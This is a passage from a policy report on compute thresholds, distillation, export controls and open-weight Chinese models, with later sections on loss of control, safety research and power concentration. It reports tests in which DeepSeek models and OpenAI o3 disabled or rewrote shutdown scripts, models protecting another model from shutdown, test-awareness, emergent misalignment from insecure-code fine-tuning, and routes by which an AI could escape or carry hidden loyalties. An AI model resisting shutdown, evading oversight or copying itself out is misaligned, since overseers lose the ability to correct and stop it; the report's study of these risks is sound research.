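At $2 per chip hour, DeepSeek's full training run cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that experiments and other development work took most of the research computing at the companies it studied, including MiniMax and Z.ai. A newcomer with $5.6 million could not simply have repeated DeepSeek's work.

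Even so, in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of the time. A model could therefore come near the frontier without triggering the extra duties.

### Newer models and a moving frontier

Kimi K3 is closer to the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, so its training compute would pass the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. Its predecessor was trained on 15.5 trillion, according to the *Kimi K2* (2025) technical report. With the same amount of data, K3 would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. The EU counts cumulative compute, so later stages such as reinforcement learning could have pushed the total over.

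Closed developers have used much more training compute than DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts DeepSeek's R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses ten times as much for OpenAI's o1, a closed reasoning model released a few months earlier.

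| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 | Rahman, from Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.33 | 6*ND* |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 0.4 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 | 6*ND* |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 | Rahman, from Epoch AI |
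| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | About 10²⁵ | About 1 | 6*ND*, assuming 16 trillion tokens |

On these estimates, K3 was trained with about a tenth of the compute threshold in California's SB 53, yet it once took over a simulated company network without help. GPT-5 also falls below the threshold, so the problem isn't limited to open or Chinese models. SB 53 still covers OpenAI if the company has trained any other model above the threshold.

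Training methods also improve, so a fixed number of operations produces a stronger model each year. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. In its announcement of K3, Moonshot reported an improvement of about 2.5 times over the year-older K2, which is almost the same pace. If that continues, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two and a half years.

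Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Regulators could raise the threshold to keep the number of covered models manageable, but more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

Users can also make up for weaker training by using more compute when they run a model, for example by letting it attempt a problem many times. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers in a single pass may require only 10²⁴ when the model uses enough extra compute per answer. None of the threshold rules reviewed in the paper imposes duties based on that extra compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests rating models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of their training and running compute. This is hard to apply to open weights because nobody knows at release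 how much compute people will later use to run them.

The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold for stricter rules if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Compute therefore works as a first filter in the EU, and a strong model trained with less compute can still come under the stricter rules if someone tests it.

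### Distillation as a way around compute limits

When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, it used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's count. For the version with 32 billion parameters, one pass through that data takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

less than a four-thousandth of V3's training compute. The distilled model scored 62.1% on GPQA-Diamond, against 71.5% for R1. The true saving is smaller, because Qwen had already gone through expensive training of its own, but Alibaba had published the result for anyone to download.

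Even very strict rules would not cover a training run as small as the Qwen distillation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an international AI agreement. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of a finished model above 10²³ FLOP. V3's training used three times the first limit, but the Qwen distillation used less than a hundredth of the second.

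Export controls also can't easily stop distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, because those outputs are text. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens that way, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its distilled Qwen models. American companies train on Chinese models' outputs too. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, an American startup, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

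Distillation has limits, however. Epoch AI estimates that it can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities by several times, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Much smaller models lose a lot of ability. The R1 distillation with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8% on GPQA-Diamond. Skill at long tasks usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning. Closed developers can also reserve their best models for selected customers.

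It is also unclear how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. If he is right, cutting off distillation would slow Chinese developers less than American officials hope.

### What remains to control after a release

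Running a model takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token. UK AISI set a limit of 100 million tokens for one simulated network attack. Processing that many tokens with K3 takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or two millionths of the EU training threshold.

Cloud checks designed to find huge training runs won't detect someone running an open-weight model, because it looks like ordinary business use. A register of chips would do slightly better. The strictest proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would regulate clusters of about 16 or more H100 chips. That could reveal someone running K3 on 32 H100s, but DeepSeek's V4 Flash fits on four. Many attackers would pay a hosting company by the token instead of running the model themselves.

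*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) helps show how much a release changes. In its basic model, people can use only the AI models they train themselves. The largest investors reach a new ability first, followed by smaller companies and eventually individuals as training gets cheaper.

At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $16 million. Pilz and colleagues report that, historically, the compute needed has halved every nine months and the price of each operation has halved every two years. If those rates continue, someone with $10,000 and the necessary skill would have to wait almost six years to train an equivalent model. Moonshot's publication of K3 made that wait unnecessary.

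Rules for a few large developers can keep a capability scarce for years if those developers keep their weights private. Once one of them publishes its weights, the rules no longer control who uses the model. Pilz and colleagues call this "irreversible proliferation".

### Why efficiency also helps the largest developers

Cheaper training doesn't necessarily let small developers overtake large ones. Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as

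*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *i* is the money invested, *f*ₕ converts money into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. When either conversion improves, a given level of performance costs less, which they call the access effect. The same budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. If DeepSeek publishes a method that halves the cost of training, OpenAI can use it to train a stronger model with the chips it already has.

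The developers that invest the most will probably keep discovering new abilities first, including dangerous ones. Governments can require them to test for those abilities and warn defenders, and the developers can use their stronger models to build defences. This is a good argument for continuing to supervise large training runs even though other developers will catch up.

The argument is weaker where a stronger model doesn't protect people from a weaker one. A leading model can find a software flaw before attackers do, but Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that even much better models can't offset the advantage. The biggest investors may also lose their lead if performance reaches a ceiling, because extra compute would add little while smaller developers kept catching up.

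Some dangerous tools need little compute. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of even the lower threshold that the revoked US order set for biological models. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance handles such specialised models poorly.

### Compute as a limit on the number of agents

Attackers still need chips to run a downloaded model, and the number of chips limits how many agents they can run and for how long. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 produced about 33 tokens per second. At that speed, a task of 100 million tokens, 2% of them output, would take about 17 hours just to write the output. An attacker can run many copies at once, but each one costs more money or needs more hardware.

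Thousands of agents working for months would need enough hardware that a cloud provider or chip seller could notice. Even Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers soon after it announced K3 because it lacked computing power, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

Chip controls can therefore reduce harms that grow with the number of agents, such as a hacking campaign against many countries at once. They do much less to prevent harms that depend on a few good answers from a model. The radicalised microbiologist described earlier, who has a university laboratory, might need less computing power for a whole project than a software company uses in a morning.

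This limit is also loosening. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. It also found that much of that capacity belongs to companies other than the leading developers. Supervising only the leading developers would therefore leave many chips on which others could run open models.

### Whether the lag shows that chip controls work

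Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This gap suggests that export controls may have had some effect, since Chinese developers might otherwise be expected to match American ones.

The difference in computing power could explain a lag of about this length. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 12.5-fold a year. Chinese developers following the same path as American ones with a tenth of the compute would then be about 11 months behind. The actual lag of seven months corresponds to a gap of only about 4.4-fold, which is consistent with distillation and copied methods making up some of the difference. This calculation is crude, because it treats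 total compute spending as training compute and relies on Moonshot's own efficiency figure.

Chips seem to be the scarce input. China has plenty of electricity, and TIME describes its AI development as bottlenecked by a lack of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a September 2026 estimate that Huawei's output of AI computing power this year is less than 4% of Nvidia's. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

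But Chinese startups also have less money, so export controls aren't the only reason for the gap. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't show how the lag changed when they took effect. According to Tom's Hardware, Bank of America analysts took K3 as evidence that Chinese companies can make large gains despite limited compute.

Some restricted chips also reach China despite the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The Decoder reported that US science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips. If he is right, weak enforcement helped Moonshot build K3, and stricter enforcement might have delayed it.

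The controls probably account for some of the lag. They give defenders extra months before each new level of ability becomes freely available, but they have not prevented any level from arriving.

### What the EU's open-source exemption leaves out

The EU's threshold still matters for open models because their exemption is narrow. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the ordinary duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those whose models pose systemic risk must still notify the Commission and take steps to ensure safety and security.

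A model the size of K3 would lose the exemption if its training passed 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 would keep it unless the Commission designated them based on their capabilities. Someone who modifies a model can also take on a provider's duties, and the Commission's non-binding guidelines set out when this happens (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

These duties are most useful before publication, because afterwards the Commission can penalise the developer but can't retrieve copies of the model. Making a Chinese company comply is a separate problem.

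### Which aims survive

Compute governance can still slow progress at the frontier. Training a model stronger than any that exists takes many chips, and distillation can't copy an ability that no model has yet. Chinese open models trail closed ones by months, so slowing closed developers would probably delay the strongest open models too, unless Chinese developers used the time to take the lead.

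States could also monitor compute to verify an agreement between them. Inspectors would mainly look for large data centres and undeclared training runs, and published weights don't make either easier to hide. But governments would first have to agree on a limit. Only four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* specify one, and their bans start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit. If training efficiency doubles every nine months, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP has to fall to 10²⁴ within two and a half years to hold the ability of permitted models constant, and openly published training methods may shorten that time.

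Once a developer has openly released a capable model, compute governance cannot keep that level of ability from spreading. Tighter controls could make large-scale use more expensive, but a small group could still run the model. A treaty that capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP would make it illegal to train another DeepSeek-V3, but people could keep using the copies they already have.

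## Loss of control and safety research on open weights

An AI system could escape human control without anyone intending harm, and an open-weight model would be harder to stop because no company can switch off every copy. In tests in autumn 2026, DeepSeek models sometimes disabled software meant to shut them down, but testers found that the models had little ability to self-replicate or to act covertly for long. Stronger closed models have behaved similarly. Open weights have helped researchers study such failures, mostly through small models that add little to the danger.

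### Why downloadable models are harder to stop

An AI agent that starts doing something its operator doesn't want could cause a catastrophe only if it also kept people from stopping it, found enough computing power to keep running, and did enormous harm before anyone could respond. If the model were closed, its developer could notice the problem and turn off the servers.

When operators run downloaded copies of a model, a thousand of them could each see the same failure once without the developer hearing of it. Even a publicly known flaw can survive into the next release. Pelrine found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek V4 Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on V4 Pro.

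Rare failures also happen more often when a model is widely used. In the week after its update on 17 October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). If all of those tokens had gone to long agent tasks of 100 million tokens each, that would have been 336,000 tasks, and a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks would have happened about three times that week. A hosting company can cut off an agent that misbehaves on its servers, but on a private machine only the operator can, and nobody checks whether the operator is monitoring the agent.

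Open weights also remove one obstacle to a model's escape. Before a closed model can run on outside machines, someone, or the model itself, must copy its weights from guarded servers. An open model's weights are already public, so an agent with stolen passwords or money to rent a server could download them and start a new copy. This would look like any other customer's work to the cloud company. The hardware needed to run a model still limits such copying, though less for smaller models such as V4 Flash.

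### Concordia AI's shutdown test

The most detailed public evidence about a Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released on 13 August. Concordia published it on 25 November, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026), although the assessment's web summary is dated 26 November. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance and had no right to review, change or block the findings.

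*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes how testers gave the model a task in a work environment containing a script, a short program that would switch the model off once the task was done. Without DeepSeek's service-level safeguards, the model rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases. In one run it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working. With the safeguards on, the rate fell to 12%. People who download the weights don't get those safeguards, so the 40% figure is the better guide to how their copies would behave.

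Neither figure is precise, and the public summary doesn't give the number of cases. A result of 40% would be consistent with a true rate of about 12% to 74% if there were ten cases, or about 30% to 50% if there were 100.

The model also showed signs of recognising the test in 80% of the runs without safeguards. If the 40% rewrite rate comes from the same runs, at least half of the rewrites happened in runs with such signs. A model that treats the situation as a puzzle might tamper with a script that it would leave alone in real work. It might instead behave better when it detects a test, in which case the rate in real work would be higher. Concordia AI urges caution in interpreting the result, and the 40% is not an estimate of how often V4 Pro would resist shutdown in ordinary use.

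Concordia found that V4 Pro had only limited ability to self-replicate, self-improve or act covertly over long periods. If a model resists shutdown but can't do these things, it causes trouble for its operator, who can still turn off the machine. This is the best reason to think that V4 Pro itself is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through loss of control, though it is weak evidence about the models of 2027. ChinaTechNews reported that DeepSeek's release policy covers both self-replication and self-improvement.

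A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, got a similar result a month earlier with the smaller V4.1 Flash. Reuters reported that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Anyone running a downloaded copy can add such an instruction, so this protection doesn't depend on DeepSeek's servers. But an operator has to think of it, and instructions don't always work. In another of Fangcun's tests, a long-running task, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, although it had instructions not to interfere.

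### Whether closed laboratories are the greater danger

Closed models have resisted shutdown too. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, researchers gave models simple mathematics problems and announced partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's closed o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. Fortune (2026) reported a study from two University of California campuses in which researchers gave seven models a task that would lead to another AI model being shut down. All seven, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, acted to protect the other model.

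| Test | Model | Condition | Runs in which the model disabled shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early tests in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* | OpenAI o3 (closed) | Warning during a task | 79% |
| Fangcun AI, October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Warning only | 39% |
| Fangcun AI, October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Instruction to allow shutdown | 2% |
| Concordia AI, November 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No service-level safeguards | 40% |
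| Concordia AI, November 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Safeguards on | 12% |

The tests differ too much to rank the models, but they give no reason to think that only open or Chinese models behave this way.

The companies with closed models also have the strongest ones. CAISI put the April version of V4 Pro about eight months behind the best public closed models, and the companies have others they haven't released. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model, is a more serious warning than any shutdown test of a DeepSeek model, because the agents attacked another company's real systems.

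If the danger of losing control depends mainly on a model's ability, it will appear first in closed laboratories, because their models are ahead. It is also easiest to stop there, provided the staff notice in time, because one company controls the servers. An open model may reach the same ability some months later, and no single company will control all the servers it runs on. The closed laboratories' lead is a good reason to supervise them closely, but it doesn't make later open releases safe. Open developers will have a warning only if the closed companies report what went wrong.

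### Which safety research needs the weights

Advocates of openness argue that publishing weights also helps researchers find and fix such failures. Researchers can do much of this work with only an API. Concordia ran its whole evaluation of V4 Pro through an API, even though DeepSeek had published the weights.

| Kind of research | What the researcher does | Is an API enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour | Sends prompts and scores the replies | Yes |
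| Reading internal activity | Records the numbers that the model calculates on the way to a reply | Rarely |
| Altering internal activity | Changes those numbers while the model runs | Rarely |
| Controlled fine-tuning | Chooses the starting model, data and training method, then examines the changed weights | Only partly, because the company limits the choices and keeps the weights |

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To read them, a researcher can train a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the activations whether, for example, a statement is false. If *h* is the list of activations, the probe calculates

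*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where σ is the logistic function, and the researcher fits *w* and *b* to examples with known answers. To alter the activations, the researcher adds a multiple of some pattern *v*,

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

and lets the model continue from *h*′. If adding the pattern makes the model lie more and removing it makes the model lie less, the pattern probably helps cause the lying and doesn't merely accompany it.

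This matters for loss of control because a model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, argue that ordinary training and testing are not robust against such deception, and that studying a model's internal mechanisms might help. They also caution that it isn't clear current methods can deal with the most serious failures, and that a partial explanation can create false confidence. Attackers can exploit the methods too. For example, researchers who found the internal pattern behind refusals also showed how to remove it.

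### Emergent misalignment in Qwen

The best-known safety finding involving a Chinese open model is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary programming requests paired with code that contained unmentioned security flaws. They then asked the models eight questions unrelated to code. Some answers were misogynistic or expressed an intent to destroy humanity. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as about 20% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 50% for GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

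The discovery didn't depend on open weights, because OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-4o through its API. Drake and Eberstadt needed open weights to work out when and why the effect occurs. They used Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose model from the same family as the one in the original study, and compared two ways of training it on the same insecure code.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning leaves the original table of weights *W* alone and learns a small correction,

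*W*′ = *W* + *BA*,

where *B* is a tall, thin table and *A* a short, wide one. For a table with 5,120 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 26 million numbers, while a correction of rank 32 adjusts about 328,000, or one eightieth as many. The low-rank method produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning.

To find out why, Drake and Eberstadt averaged the model's activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. They call the resulting pattern the misalignment persona. When they added it to a related Qwen model that hadn't had the harmful training, 2.8% of that model's answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% with random patterns. When they removed the pattern from a model trained on openly harmful data, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%.

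They also tested remedies. One was inoculation, in which the training prompts openly ask for the bad behaviour so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. On the insecure code, this cut the rate from 4.75% to zero. Another remedy, steering a model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, instead raised its misalignment from about 24% to 50%.

Low-rank fine-tuning is much cheaper than full fine-tuning, so people adapting a downloaded model are most likely to use it. Well-meaning users with flawed data could create misaligned copies by accident, and the original developer wouldn't know. However, the study's evidence comes from one model family, and some results rest on a single training run. Training on openly harmful medical advice also caused misalignment under full fine-tuning.

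### Political censorship as a test of lie detection

Researchers usually test lie detection on models they have trained to lie, so that they know the truth. These planted lies may be easier to detect than lies that arise in ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political subjects. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong but occasionally give correct ones, so they have learned the facts.

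The researchers wrote 90 questions on 12 such subjects and compiled more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored American model's answers. They then tested ways to make two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, answer truthfully. Fine-tuning the models on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to Chinese politics was one method that worked. Over ten answers per question, the smaller model stated 26% of the facts before this training and 73% after it. The training examples didn't contain the new facts, so they must have come from the model itself.

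Detecting the lies was easier than expected. When the researchers showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, the censored model judged the answer's truth almost as well as an uncensored model did. Probes took less compute and did about as well on the smaller model. No method removed all the false answers.

Of these methods, fine-tuning, probes and changes to activations need the weights. But one of the strongest methods puts 16 truthful answers to other questions in the prompt, which works through an API. Developers also trained political censorship into the model on a known list of subjects, so detecting it may be much easier than detecting a model that deceives people in pursuit of a goal nobody knows about.

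### How much research uses Chinese models

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that had used language models for research. The count covers every field, so it is only a rough guide to safety research. These are the shares for the first half of 2026, with the last column calculated from Dunivin's counts:

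| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT (mostly closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% | 57% |
| Alibaba Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% | 48% |
| Meta Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% | 18% |
| Google Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% | 10% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% | 4% |
| Moonshot Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% | 3% |

Qwen appeared in nearly half of the papers, while Kimi, whose models are much larger, appeared in only 3%. Publication delays explain some of the difference, since K3 came out after the count ended.

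Researchers outside China depend on these models less than the totals suggest. Among papers that used a single model family, Dunivin estimates that 37% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, compared with 9% of those with no visible link to China. Papers with no visible link used other open models about twice as often as Chinese ones.

### Whether the findings carry over

Emergent misalignment occurs in both Qwen and OpenAI's closed models, but at different rates. An estimate of GPT-4.1's rate based on Qwen2.5-Coder's would have been wrong by a factor of ten. The explanation transfers better than the rate. OpenAI's own researchers found a "misaligned persona" inside GPT-4o, and strengthening or weakening it also changed the model's behaviour.

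Casademunt and colleagues found that their two best prompting methods also worked on three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1, but they did not test closed models that are censored. Small open models are therefore useful for discovering a mechanism or testing a remedy, but they are a poor guide to how often a stronger model will fail, and they can't show failures that require more ability than they have.

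### Whether older or smaller models would do

Both Qwen studies used small models. Qwen2.5-32B came out in 2024 and has about one ninetieth as many parameters as Kimi K3. Casademunt and colleagues chose models that would fit on one chip. When they moved on to the largest open models, they dropped every method that required the weights because the models were too big, so the published weights gave them little that an API wouldn't have.

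The benefit to research is therefore a good reason to publish small and medium-sized models, but a much weaker reason to publish the largest. A developer could release its strongest weights a year or two late and keep most of that benefit, though outsiders could not examine the internals of the models people were using in the meantime.

Some safety research needs more than a small model, though. Shutdown tests, for example, need a model that can work as an agent. As more failures depend on high ability, researchers will need stronger open models to study them.

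American open models could replace Qwen for much of this work, though with some drawbacks. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compared 23 open models, 14 of which were Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. At several sizes, Alibaba provides a raw version, a version trained to follow instructions and a version that screens for harmful content, so researchers can study the effects of size and training separately. OpenAI's gpt-oss comes in two sizes and has no raw version. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) warned that Chinese export controls could be devastating for research institutions abroad that rely on these models. But the copies those institutions already have would keep working, and much of the research uses older models.

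### Supervised access as an alternative

Researchers can also study a model's internals without its weights being published if the developer gives them access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

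Embedding evaluators in AI companies is a better way to judge whether a particular powerful model is safe than releasing its weights. Embedded evaluators can examine a model before release, when the company can still fix or withhold it. They can also run risky experiments, such as training a model to misbehave, without releasing the resulting model.

Supervised access works less well for the wider science. Six people can't do the work of the researchers behind more than 21,000 papers that used Qwen in the first half of 2026. The company decides who gets access and what they may study, which tends to exclude students, critics and researchers in poorer countries. Scientists without access also can't repeat the experiments, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can download Qwen2.5-32B and check Drake and Eberstadt's results.

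Small open models and supervised access to the strongest models would preserve most of the research benefit without publishing the most capable weights. This would depend on companies continuing to admit outside researchers, and no Chinese developer has announced a comparable programme. Concordia tested V4 Pro only through an API, so the published weights remain the main way for outside researchers to study the internals of DeepSeek's largest models.

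## Open weights and the concentration of power

Published weights keep people from losing access to AI, but they do much less to restrain a company or government whose AI is stronger than everyone else's. The fourth premise of the case for openness is that spreading power over AI protects against some of the worst outcomes. This premise is therefore more convincing for everyday uses than for a model that could help someone take over a country.

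### How AI could help a small group seize power

A few companies or a government could gain sole control of decisive AI abilities and use them against rivals or citizens. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought explain why AI would make this easier. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they could refuse. AI systems that did those people's jobs would remove the obstacle. Davidson and his colleagues describe three routes to power, and open weights affect each of them differently:

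| Route to power | How open weights could help prevent it | How they could make it easier |
|---|---|---|
| A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the leader | Opponents and journalists have AI of their own | The leader can retrain a downloaded model without any company's consent |
| A developer hides a loyalty to itself in a model that others rely on | Outsiders can examine the weights | A popular model carries the hidden loyalty into everything people build on it |
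| A small group has AI abilities that nobody else has | Others get similar abilities some months later | The group can learn from published methods too |

Advocates of openness rarely discuss how a leader could use a downloaded model. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A company that runs its own model can at least dispute how a government uses it, but once the company publishes the weights, it has no way to refuse.

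A coup in one country would usually fall far short of a global catastrophe. It could reach that scale if the new rulers killed millions, as several twentieth-century dictatorships did, or if they used their lead in AI to dominate other countries. It might also be unusually hard to reverse, because rulers who didn't need soldiers or workers would have less to fear from mutinies and strikes. Estimates of the likelihood are even more speculative than those for biological attacks, where researchers can at least run laboratory trials.

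### The argument that cheap open models prevent it

Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. People who depend on a few AI suppliers are at the mercy of those companies and of the governments that control them.
2. Cheap open models limit what the suppliers can charge.
3. Nobody can withdraw an open model from people who have a copy.
4. Countries without a leading AI company can run and adapt open models themselves.

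The conclusion is that open models make it harder for anyone to gain decisive control.

An episode in June 2026 supports the third premise. The US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees, and that the company concluded it had to disable both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was due to return worldwide the next day, according to DW. Selected government organisations had been allowed to use Mythos 5 again four days earlier. The order did not affect people running DeepSeek V4 Pro on their own machines.

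Such episodes worry Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) argues that an institution that controls access to the best technology can begin to see itself as the technology's governor. Konwinski considers many leaders of AI companies thoughtful, but adds that "good intentions are not a governance system".

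Companies with closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out, and critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks suspect them of seeking rules that would keep competitors out. Their commercial interest is a good reason to check their claims about danger, but it doesn't make those claims false.

The premise that open models push down the price of closed ones holds mainly for work that open models can do well. Suppose an open model does a job for $20. A closed model that does it equally well can't cost much more, but one that saves the customer another $100 of staff time can cost up to $120. After DeepSeek's price rise in August, output from Fable 5, one of the best closed models, still cost more than 12 times as much as peak-hour output from V4 Pro.

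### How widely people use Chinese models

Hugging Face's August 2026 download count is the newest from an organisation that holds the underlying data. It recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) by CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes this as a six-month total, whereas CCPIT describes it as cumulative across all platforms. China's industry ministry puts downloads of all Chinese open models at over 10 billion, according to People's Daily (人民日报), which did not explain the method.

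*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has a narrower but better documented count, which covers about 1,500 general language models. Chinese models overtook American ones in its data in the summer of 2025. Two other measures come from Chinese state media citing outside data. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports token use on the marketplace OpenRouter. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports a South Korean think tank's study of which models local developers build on.

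| Measure | Period | Chinese models | American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, leading families | 2026, to mid-August | Qwen: 2.045 billion | Google: 418 million; Meta: 227 million | CCPIT |
| Downloads of general language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Tokens processed through OpenRouter | 5–11 October 2026 | 86.7 trillion | 19.0 trillion | Chu |
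| Base models of 1,845 South Korean releases | January to August 2026 | 49.3% | 35.9% | Ma |

By mid-November, Chinese models' weekly use on OpenRouter had reached 119.1 trillion tokens, 37% more than in the October week. Dunivin found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use in 2026 among scientific papers that relied on a single model family.

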